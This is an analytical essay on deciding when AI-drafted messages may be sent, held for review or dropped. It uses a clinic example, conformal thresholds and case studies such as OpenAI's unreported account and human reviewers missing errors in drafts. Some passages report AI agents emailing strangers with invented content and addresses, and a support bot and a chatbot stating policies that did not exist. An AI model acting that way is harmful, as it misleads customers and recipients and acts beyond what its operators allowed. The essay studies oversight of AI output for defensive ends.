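Conformal methods use past cases with known outcomes to set a threshold, without trusting the model's stated confidence. The threshold keeps the error rate below a chosen limit, provided new cases resemble the past ones.

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) is the version closest to a send gate. It selects AI outputs that are safe to use as they are and leaves the rest to human experts. In one example, a hospital would pass a set of AI-written radiology reports to doctors only if nearly all of them matched what an expert would have written.

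Suppose the clinic has 999 past drafts that staff have graded as right or wrong, and 200 new drafts to decide on. It wants at most 2% of the messages it sends to be wrong. The method works like this:

1. A separate program, trained on other graded drafts, gives every old and new draft a quality score.
2. For each new draft, the program counts the wrong old drafts that scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by 1,000. A low result means that few bad drafts have ever scored so well.
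3. The program looks for the most lenient cut-off that still meets the target. Say 150 of the new drafts have a result of 0.015 or less. About 0.015 × 200 = 3 wrong drafts should get past that cut-off, and 3 out of 150 is 2%, so the gate can send all 150.
4. The other 50 go to a reviewer.

The guarantee holds for any model and any quality score, but with a poor score the gate must hold more drafts. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), keeping the error rate within a 20% limit required refusing over 80% of programming tasks with one score, but only 30% with a better one.

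Even with a perfect score, the system must hold some drafts if its error rate is above the target. Kotte shows that if a share *μ* of all outputs is wrong and the target share among those sent is *α*, the system must hold at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of all outputs. If 10% of the clinic's drafts are wrong and it wants no more than 2% of those it sends to be wrong, it must hold at least 82 of every 1,000. The clinic can calculate this before buying anything, and if its staff can't read that many drafts, it needs a better drafting model or a looser target.

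The guarantee fails when new cases differ from the graded ones. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Two medical studies, neither about language models, tested a related method that gives a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used data from the COVID-19 pandemic and found that, on later data, the sets contained the right answer between 12% and 100% of the time. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) found that the rate for a kidney-disease model fell to between 22% and 25% on patients from a different hospital population.

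The kidney study sensibly suggests using such a collapse as an alarm, but the alarm works only if somebody keeps grading live cases. Kotte also tested a monitor that was given the right answer for every output, released or not. It correctly approved no threshold in any of the 16 transfers. For the clinic, that means grading a random sample of all its drafts every week, including ones the gate has already sent, because reviewers who see only held drafts can't tell whether the sent ones are getting worse.

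The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across everything the gate sends. If the clinic sends 1,000 messages and 20 are urgent, all 20 could be wrong without exceeding the 2% limit. The clinic can set a separate threshold for each category, but it then needs enough graded drafts in each, and urgent categories tend to have the fewest.

Finally, any grading mistakes carry over into the method's results. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a study of AI-written database queries, found that the reported risk depended on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. If the clinic's graders miss 70% of faulty drafts, a guaranteed error rate of 2% could really be 6.7%.

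### When nobody can price the harms

Nobody knows the true values of *W* and *D*. A breach of privacy and a late diagnosis have no common unit, and the figure of 100 for a wrong letter is made up. This uncertainty matters only where a different value would change the decision. The table below takes the routine letter, with a miss rate of 0.1, and makes *W* and *D* ten times larger or smaller, one at a time.

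| Prices | Drop below | Send above | With no reviewer, send above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 100, *D* = 20 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| *W* = 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| *W* = 10 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| *D* = 200 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| *D* = 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the letter is worth so little that no draft is worth reviewing.

In every row, the gate should never send a routine letter unread if it is only 70% likely to be right and a reviewer is available. The harm from a dropped case, *D*, doesn't affect the choice between sending and reviewing, because a review that passes every good draft loses none of them. So a clinic that can't estimate *D* can still decide which drafts may skip review, as long as the letter is worth a reviewer's time and the delay does little harm.

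The decision to send the urgent message is even less sensitive to errors in the estimated harms. With nobody to review the message, the gate should send it if the probability that it is right is above 0.09. A tenfold change in the estimated harm of either sending a wrong message or withholding a right one raises that cut-off to at most 0.50, so the gate should still send a message that is more likely right than wrong. If neither estimate is off by more than tenfold, the cut-off can exceed 0.50 only when both are wrong, in opposite directions.

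The choice between sending and dropping a routine letter when nobody can review it isn't robust, because the cut-off in the test ranges from 0.33 to 0.98. That range covers most of the drafts the clinic would be unsure about. But the clinic rarely has to choose, because a routine letter can wait. At the original prices, a letter with *p* at 0.9 costs 10 to send tonight and 3 to review in the morning, so waiting is better unless the delay costs more than 7.

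Misjudging *W* usually doesn't change which category has the lower cut-off for sending, either. If the clinic has misjudged *W* by the same factor for routine and urgent messages, urgent messages still have the lower cut-off. The order can reverse if the clinic has underestimated the harm of a wrong urgent message and overestimated the harm of a wrong routine letter.

Working out the threshold that an error weighting implies is also a good way to test the weighting. One of the systems in the Medicaid study treated a missed hazard as 25 times worse than a false alarm, which means flagging any message with more than a 1 in 26 (3.8%) chance of a hazard. The average message had an 8.2% chance, so it is unsurprising that one version of that system flagged 91% of all messages. Even the 244 messages that at most one of the 13 systems flagged had a hazard rate of 4.1%, so by that weighting a person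 should have read those as well.

Managers who still don't want to put a figure on the harm from an error can limit the number of reviews instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises the harm from errors while keeping the share of cases the classifier declines to decide below a fixed level. A clinic with five hours of nursing time a week can review 100 drafts, and it should use those reviews where they prevent the most harm. It still has to judge whether a wrong test result is worse than a wrong reminder, but that is much easier than putting a figure on the harm from either one.

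## Dropped cases and wrongly sent messages in practice

The cut-offs for sending depend on *W*, the harm from a wrongly sent message, and *D*, the harm from a dropped case. Most of that harm falls on people outside the organisation that chooses the cut-offs.

### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada. According to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), they flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the usage rules and whether to tell the police, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

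OpenAI's rule for alerting the police required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. About a dozen employees debated Van Rootselaar's case, reports Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The company decided the case fell short of the threshold, banned her account and did not alert the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed. On February 10, 2026, according to the authorities, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the killings.

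The two sides dispute who made the decision. Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended calling the police and that its public-relations side overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Bond that this was false.

The check in this case finished and returned "no", so neither a fail-closed nor a fail-open default applied. But the old criteria may have treated missing information as a sign of safety. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has made them more flexible, because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Somebody planning violence has little reason to tell a chatbot the date, so not mentioning one is weak evidence of safety.

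O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds its detection software uses. It had begun revising the criteria "several months" before her letter of February 26, so possibly before the shooting. If it had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, this one should have come up again. An organisation that loosens a rule for sending needs to apply the new rule to the cases it dropped under the old one. Canada's AI minister asked for roughly that in March. He wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, and said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him reassessments were already under way (Osman, 2026).

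It's uncertain whether a report would have prevented the attack. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, asserts that one telephone call could have prevented it, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. But *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (Jones and Acharya, 2026) reports that the police already knew of Van Rootselaar's mental-health problems and had removed guns from her home and later returned them. *D* for a warning is therefore the harm multiplied by the chance that the warning would have averted it. Even if that chance was one in ten, *D* was very large here.

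With a lower threshold for reporting, the police would also receive private conversations from users who meant nothing by them. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor and report on their email, and that he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. This objection is strongest against reports that software sends without human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, and only a limited subset receives the deeper investigation that can lead to a call to the police.

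OpenAI also sends alerts to parents who link their accounts to a teenager's. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (October 2026) described a test by the watchdog Common Sense Media. Testers posing as teenagers opened more than a dozen accounts and talked to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, in some cases for an hour. The linked parent accounts got only a handful of alerts. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls finished activating. If so, the test revealed a different problem, which is that parents who have just switched the alerts on can't tell that they aren't working yet.

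### Kerr County's missing flood alerts

During the Texas floods of July 2025, the county's warning system had the same weakness as a hold queue that nobody monitors, though no AI was involved.

At 1:14 a.m. on July 4, before a flood that killed more than 100 people, the National Weather Service sent a flash-flood warning to phones and weather radios in Kerr County. Its alerts can lack local instructions, such as who should evacuate. County officials can send those instructions to a few chosen streets through IPAWS, the federal alert system, but no federal rule requires them to. According to ProPublica, the county's top official was asleep 100 miles away, the sheriff was asleep at home, and the emergency manager was ill in bed. At 4:03 the weather service told people to seek higher ground. At about 5:00 the county sent a message through CodeRed, a local service that reaches only people who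 have signed up. When someone finally woke the emergency manager, he decided not to use IPAWS because the weather service had already issued more than a dozen alerts.

Texas passed a law that September requiring sirens in flood-prone areas. Sirens don't need a written message, but a person or system still has to set them off. Sonoma County, California, made a more thorough change after the 2017 fires, when it sent no IPAWS alerts and two dozen people died. It expanded its emergency office from five employees to 20, wrote templates in advance, and sent 59 alerts in the 2020 fire season. Nobody in the county died in that year's two major fires, though ProPublica notes that these moved more slowly through crowded areas.

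ProPublica found at least 15 major disasters since 2016 in which the worst-hit communities sent no IPAWS alerts or sent them too late. Reviewers had finished examining 11 of them and blamed poor training or planning in nine. Because ProPublica counted only disasters, its count can't show how often officials were right to withhold an alert.

Officials also have personal reasons for not sending alerts. The emergency manager of Yancey County, North Carolina, once sent an alert that spilled into a neighbouring county, and his angry counterpart there telephoned him. He sent no alert before Hurricane Helene, which killed 11 people in his county. Hawaii fired the employee who sent a false missile warning in 2018. People know whom to blame for a false alarm like that one or the countywide alert during the Kenneth Fire. Blame is harder to assign when no warning is sent, because the people who die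 can't complain and officials can usually say that someone else's warning should have been enough.

### Child-abuse reports that police cannot open

US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. Software detects much of the material, and some companies send reports that no employee has looked at.

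Even a correct report of this kind can be of little immediate use. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse reports delay investigations*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian, NCMEC and the police need a warrant to open these reports unless someone at the company has reviewed the content. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. An officer who opens a file that an employee has already viewed learns nothing new, but opening one that only software has examined may count as a new search. A federal appeals court ruled this way in *United States v. Wilson* in 2021, though other appeals courts have been more lenient where the file matches a known image. Getting a warrant can take days or weeks, evidence may disappear in the meantime, and automated reports often lack the details that a warrant requires.

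Investigators notice this error at once, but most of the harm falls on the child in the picture. In 2024 Congress extended the time companies must keep reported material from 90 days to a year, which gives the police more time but doesn't shorten the wait.

Having a person review content before a report is sent may take less labor than expected. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. If one person looked at each piece for a minute, the work would take about 2,100 hours, or two full-time employees for the half-year. The work is harrowing, and a social network the size of Facebook would need far more people. The number of reports overstates the number of offenders, since OpenAI may file several on the same user or content.

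### Thank-you letters and invented policies

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer and email account, pursue goals set by their operators. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to perform random acts of kindness. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 looked for people to thank and emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. No rule stopped the agents from writing to strangers, and no person read the email before it was sent. Pike replied furiously in public. The programmer Simon Willison traced the email to the experiment within a day or so and found that other well-known programmers had received similar ones.

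The operators then instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email. They had already had a warning earlier that autumn when, by their own account, the agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions, but few arrived because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. The programme had no working safeguard at that point. An instruction is only a modest improvement, because an agent can still overlook it.

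Customer-service bots make a more serious mistake when they answer a question about company policy without checking it. In April 2025, the code editor Cursor was logging customers out when they switched computers. Those who wrote to support got a reply from "Sam", an AI, saying that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy, and the cause was a bug. Some customers cancelled before a Cursor founder apologised online. Cursor refunded the user who had reported the problem and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

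Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's rules didn't allow this, and it refused to pay. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the policy page that contradicted it, so a check that only required a link would have let the answer through. The check would have had to compare the answer with the page and hold the answer if the two disagreed or no page existed.

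In both cases the customer bore the cost at first, then complained and quoted the company's own words, after which the company bore the cost.

### Reports of software flaws

Both errors occur in security reporting. A false report wastes the time of the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. A real flaw that nobody reports, or that a maintainer overlooks among false reports, leaves users exposed.

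Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a file-transfer program built into a vast number of devices. He wrote in July 2025 that only about one in 20 of that year's security reports had described a genuine flaw, and that about a fifth of all reports looked like AI-written junk. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. Even at the low end, that is 30 hours of work per genuine flaw. The senders often hadn't checked their AI tools' output. In January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

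AI tools can also produce excellent reports. In autumn 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers ran several such tools on curl and sent the project a list of possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes.

Anthropic, whose models find large numbers of flaws, said in April 2026 that professional reviewers confirmed serious flaws by hand before it told the maintainers, so as not to flood them. A backlog remains despite this checking. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger, reported by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

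The other 96% of reports may still have been valid. Some were probably recent or minor, and maintainers may have fixed others without anyone updating the ledger. But the figure suggests that review before sending solves only part of the problem. A reviewer can confirm that every report is true, yet the recipient may still be unable to act on 5,000 of them. The sender then has to choose which flaws to report first, and a serious flaw at the back of a long queue is close to being a dropped case.

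### Crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts's study of money laundering, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), explains how fining banks for missed reports can make their reports less useful, even when everybody behaves sensibly. Banks watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to decide whom to investigate. A bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions it finds less suspicious. The government gets more reports, but each carries less information. In the extreme case, the bank reports everything, which is no more useful to investigators than reporting nothing.

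The same reasoning applies to an AI company that reports dangerous users. Suppose its software flags 1,000 accounts. Twenty have a 50% chance of involving a real danger, 180 have a 5% chance, and 800 have a 0.25% chance, so about 21 are dangerous. Each report costs the company 1 unit, and the police can investigate 50 reports properly. The company reports an account when the penalty for missing a danger, multiplied by the chance of danger, exceeds 1 unit.

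| Penalty for a missed danger | The company reports accounts above | Reports | Real dangers among them | Dangers the police find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 200 | 19 | about 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 21 | about 1 |

The harshest penalty roughly doubles the number of dangers that the company reports and cuts the number that the police find by nine-tenths.

The result assumes that the police must pick reports at random. If each report included the company's estimate of the risk, the police could investigate the 20 most likely cases first and then 30 from the next group, and would find 11 or 12 dangers. The only harm from extra reports would then be the time spent sorting them. An AI system that alerts people should therefore rank its alerts, and its confidence must be calibrated well enough for the ranking to be reliable.

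Takáts found that US data fitted the model. After Congress raised the penalties in 2001, banks filed more reports while prosecutions for money laundering fell. Other things also changed in those years, so this evidence is only suggestive. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. By that reasoning, curl's rewards were the opposite of a fee, since the project paid people to send reports and the senders lost almost nothing when they were wrong.

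OpenAI now faces the incentives described in the model. No fine compelled it to report Van Rootselaar, but the lawsuits mean that another missed case could be very expensive. OpenAI used to refer 15 to 30 cases to the police in a typical year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a brief summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), citing a company post, reports over 200 referrals in that quarter alone, which is at least 26 times the old rate when annualized. About two referrals a day, spread over many police forces, are unlikely to overwhelm any of them, and the old threshold was probably too high. But OpenAI didn't break the referrals down by outcome, so outsiders can't tell whether the additional ones are as informative as the earlier ones.

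If a clinic's managers investigate every missed chest-pain alert but never count false ones, whoever configures the assistant will make it alert the on-call doctor about everything, and the doctor will start to ignore the phone.

### Why the evidence is lopsided

| Case | Who bore the harm | Who brought it to light | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported account | The victims and their families | Journalists, after the shooting | Records that only OpenAI holds |
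| Missing flood alerts | Residents and campers | Survivors, journalists and legislators | A disaster that people could compare with the alert log |
| Unopenable abuse reports | Children, and the police | Investigators | The reports |
| Agents' emails | The recipients | A recipient, almost at once | The email |
| Invented policies | Customers | Customers | The reply or a screenshot |
| Poor reports of flaws | Maintainers and users | Maintainers | The reports |

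A wrongly sent message leaves a document and usually somebody with a reason to complain, while most dropped cases leave neither. The two dropped cases in the table became public because many people died. If OpenAI had declined to report someone who went on to injure one person, quite possibly nobody outside the company would ever have connected the injury to that decision. British Columbia's officials asked to see Van Rootselaar's conversations, and OpenAI refused, according to Narcity.

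Published cases therefore make wrong messages look common and mostly petty, and dropped cases look rare and catastrophic. Neither impression is a sound basis for setting *W*, *D* or a threshold. An organisation that learns only from complaints will also gradually hold more messages, because each wrong message leads to a complaint and a new restriction, while the cases dropped because of that restriction lead to no complaints. A disaster caused by a dropped case can make the organisation abruptly hold fewer.

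### Auditing the messages that never went out

An organisation can estimate how many cases it dropped by checking a random sample of the drafts it held or discarded. Suppose that over ten weeks the clinic's system handles 10,000 messages, discards 600 drafts and holds 400.

1. The clinic keeps every discarded draft, along with the message that prompted it and the reason for discarding it.
2. A program picks 100 of the 600 at random. Staff must not choose them, because they would pick the interesting ones.
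3. A nurse who didn't work on the original cases reads each one, checks the patient's record and, where necessary, rings the patient to find out whether she needed a message and got one some other way.
4. If four of the 100 patients needed a message and never got it, the estimate is 4% of 600, or 24 dropped cases. With a sample this small, the true number could be anywhere from about 7 to 60.
5. The nurse does the same for 100 of the 400 held drafts and counts those that went out too late. If there are ten, the estimate is another 40, with a range of about 20 to 70.

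The clinic's best estimate is then 64 dropped cases. If five patients complained during those weeks, complaints revealed about one case in 13. A fair comparison sets the estimated drops against the errors in the clinic's weekly sample of sent messages, because comparing audited drops with complaints about wrong messages would repeat the bias.

Random samples work badly when the cases that matter are rare. If a company discards a million flags and one in 1,000 was a real danger, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The usual remedy is to sample most heavily just below the threshold. Suppose 1,000 discarded cases were near misses and 99,000 had low scores. If auditors check 200 near misses and find six that needed a message, they can estimate that 30 of the 1,000 did. If they check 300 low-scoring cases and find none, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 990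 cases. Auditors therefore still have to sample the low-scoring group, because most of the uncertainty is there.

Auditors also make mistakes. The organiser can include old cases with known outcomes and see how many the auditors catch. For police referrals, the outcome is often unknowable, because a threat that came to nothing may never have been serious. In those cases, an audit can show only whether a second group of reviewers would decide differently under the current criteria.

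Auditing the discarded cases also misses those that no detector flagged, such as Van Rootselaar's second account. Reviewers can look for these by sampling all incoming messages. That is practical for a clinic, but for a chatbot it would require staff to read the private conversations of people whom nobody suspects of anything. Common Sense Media avoided this problem by having testers create the dangerous conversations themselves and count the alerts that arrived. A third method is to compare the number of messages of each type with the number expected. A weekly chart of these counts would have exposed the Boston hospital's missing lead-test reminders.

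OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. The company has promised anonymised examples and relevant data. Readers will learn little about dropped cases from the number of referrals. Outside experts could measure dropped cases better by reviewing a random sample of the accounts that OpenAI banned for violence without telling the police, and judging how many it should have reported.

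## Whether human review of drafts catches errors

Most organisations rely on a person to read each draft before it goes out, which is a simpler safeguard than audits. Products such as Epic's and Oracle's normally run in "draft only" mode, and a system that otherwise sends messages on its own can switch to that mode when a check fails.

A draft-only rule limits the damage from a runaway program, which can't send 1,000 letters in a minute if a person must click to send each one. Whether the rule stops a single faulty letter depends on how often reviewers miss errors. In one small test that measured this directly, doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

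### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes into commission errors, where a clinician follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where a clinician fails to act because the software didn't prompt it. A nurse makes a commission error if she approves a draft with the wrong dose, and an omission error if she approves a reply about tablets and overlooks that the patient felt faint. Omission errors are harder to avoid because every sentence in the draft may be true.

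The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?* of how wrong suggestions affect reviewers comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

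The first ten mammograms resemble the 14-day trial that Nylas recommends before an agent may send messages on its own. Two weeks of correct drafts are some evidence that the assistant works, but they may also lead staff to think that checking is a waste of time.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the most relevant test for patient messages in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it in the simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

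- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and the average doctor missed about two-thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged.

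If at least 13 doctors missed an error and at most nine left the draft untouched, at least four edited the draft without correcting the error. So a log of whether a reviewer changed the draft can't show whether she checked the facts.

The doctors were largely unaware of how much they had missed. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% judged the drafts safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had sent at least one message containing an error.

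This was a small simulation in one region. With 20 doctors, a measured miss rate of 65% for one draft is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. The doctors may have been less careful than usual because the patients were fictitious, or more careful because they knew researchers would examine their replies. Four errors are too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a draft. Since every doctor worked from drafts, the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies.

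Real reviewers could easily miss a larger share of errors, because real drafts may contain fewer of them. Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors paid less attention because most of the drafts were fine. Suppose that 100 of the clinic's 1,000 weekly drafts are faulty, and an alert nurse catches 70 and misses 30. Then the clinic buys a better assistant that produces only 20 faulty drafts a week, and the nurse pays less attention and misses two-thirds of them. Patients are better off, since they receive about 13 faulty messages a week instead of 30. But at three minutes a draft, the nurse still spends 50 hours a week on review and catches only about seven errors, or one for every seven hours of reading.

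Drafts from newer systems may also be more convincing without being much more accurate. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) found that clinicians rating replies to 51 messages preferred those from two newer systems to the drafts from Epic's software. The newer replies were rated higher mainly for completeness and empathy, with smaller differences in correctness. Clinicians still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations, and the study concluded that people need to review the replies before sending them.

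### How a draft changes the reply

An older experiment suggests that a draft with no obvious errors can still influence a doctor's judgement. In a 2023 experiment reported in *The effect of using a large language model* (2024), Chen, Guevara and colleagues asked six cancer doctors in Boston to answer simulated patient messages, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from GPT-4, a leading model at the time.

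The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169, and the doctors cut them only to 160. The edited replies were statistically indistinguishable from the drafts in content, but clearly different from the doctors' own. The drafts included more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, but less often included instructions to come in or the doctor's next steps.

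The doctors also agreed with each other much more when they worked from drafts. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This could be an improvement, since patients benefit from consistent advice, but if the shared draft understates the urgency of a symptom, all the doctors may make the same mistake. The doctors judged that sending a draft unedited would risk severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings and death in one, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the case was.

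Newer models still leave out things that a doctor would include. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models they tested did so in 2% without special instructions. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who checks only the statements in the draft would find little to correct, because the fault is a missing question.

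### Low use and a high miss rate

Most doctors don't use drafts all the time at work, even though they accept them readily in experiments. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts, nearly always had to edit them, and didn't consistently save time. An earlier review, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), lists pilots in which staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the 17.5% pilot, use rose to 35.8% after nurses joined. Staff in that pilot sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

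*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of 19.4% among 75 staff at a large New York health system. Those who used the drafts responded about 7%, or roughly 20 seconds, faster, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Opening the patient's record to check one dose could take a nurse that long. At UC San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* found that doctors saved no time replying and took longer to read their messages.

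These figures are compatible with the simulation because they measure something different. The rate of use covers all drafts, including the many that clinicians discard at a glance because they are too long, irrelevant or wrong in tone. The miss rate covers only faulty drafts, in a simulation where every doctor had to start from the draft. A doctor who discards four out of five drafts may still trust the fifth too much, especially if they kept it because it sounded right.

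*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58% of cases. In more than half of those replies, they kept almost none of the draft. In the rest, about a quarter of all replies, they typically kept 86% of its words. So the clinicians tended either to abandon a draft or to keep most of it, and errors are most likely to reach a patient through the drafts that clinicians keep.

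Suppose the clinic's staff use 200 of 1,000 drafts in a week, 5% of those 200 contain an error, and reviewers miss two-thirds of the errors. About seven faulty replies then reach patients, less than 1% of the week's mail. If staff come to like the drafts and use 600 a week, the number rises to 20, though managers would probably regard the higher usage as a success.

Another reason frequent editing is weak evidence of careful checking is that clinicians disagree about what a good reply contains. Seegmiller and colleagues trained models on most of 146,000 real conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system, then tested the drafts on about 700 cases. They estimated editing by comparing each draft with a clinician's reply, and no clinician used the drafts on live messages. By this measure, the best models would reduce editing by 25% to 26%. Using one clinician's reply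 as the draft for another would reduce it by 24%. Much of the editing in live pilots may therefore reflect personal preference.

### Approval fatigue

When software asks for permission too often, people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its programming agent accept more than nine in ten permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who has just approved 50 harmless actions is less likely to notice a dangerous one.

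People also require fewer approvals as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

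Relying on someone to interrupt the system suits programming, where people can test code before they release it and often undo a bad change. A patient may already have a letter by the time somebody interrupts, so this approach doesn't suit outgoing messages.

In the same study, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower. The data also cover only one company's models, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The 0.8% and 73% figures don't show how often a person approved the irreversible actions, which matters most for messages.

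Still, the 0.8% is a good argument for giving irreversible actions their own approval step. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and asks about every one, a person who clicks "approve" out of habit will also approve the eight that nobody can undo. If it asks only about those eight, the person can spend several minutes on each. Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. A separate approval step for sending messages is compatible with that view.

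The main job of the clinic's assistant is sending messages, so a much larger share of its actions are irreversible. If it takes ten steps to handle each message, and only the last one sends anything, asking for approval only at that step cuts the requests from 10,000 a week to 1,000. Reading those would still take 50 hours a week. The clinic would have to narrow the requests further, for instance to messages that contain test results or go to a new recipient.

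### Making better use of a reviewer's attention

The New York data support asking reviewers to look at fewer drafts. The software there wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. The researchers estimated that reading the draft as well as the message added 135% to reading time. In NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, they suggest writing drafts only for messages where a draft is likely to help. They didn't test whether staff would then catch more errors.

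Having a nurse read only the drafts that the clinic's gate selects could catch more errors than having her read them all, even if the selection is imperfect. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and a nurse who reads them all misses two-thirds of the faulty ones, so she catches about 17. If the gate selects 200 drafts that include 35 of the faulty ones and she reads only those, she catches more than before as long as she misses less than about 52% of the 35. Her reading also takes 10 hours instead of 50. However, nobody reads the other 800 drafts, which include 15 faulty ones.

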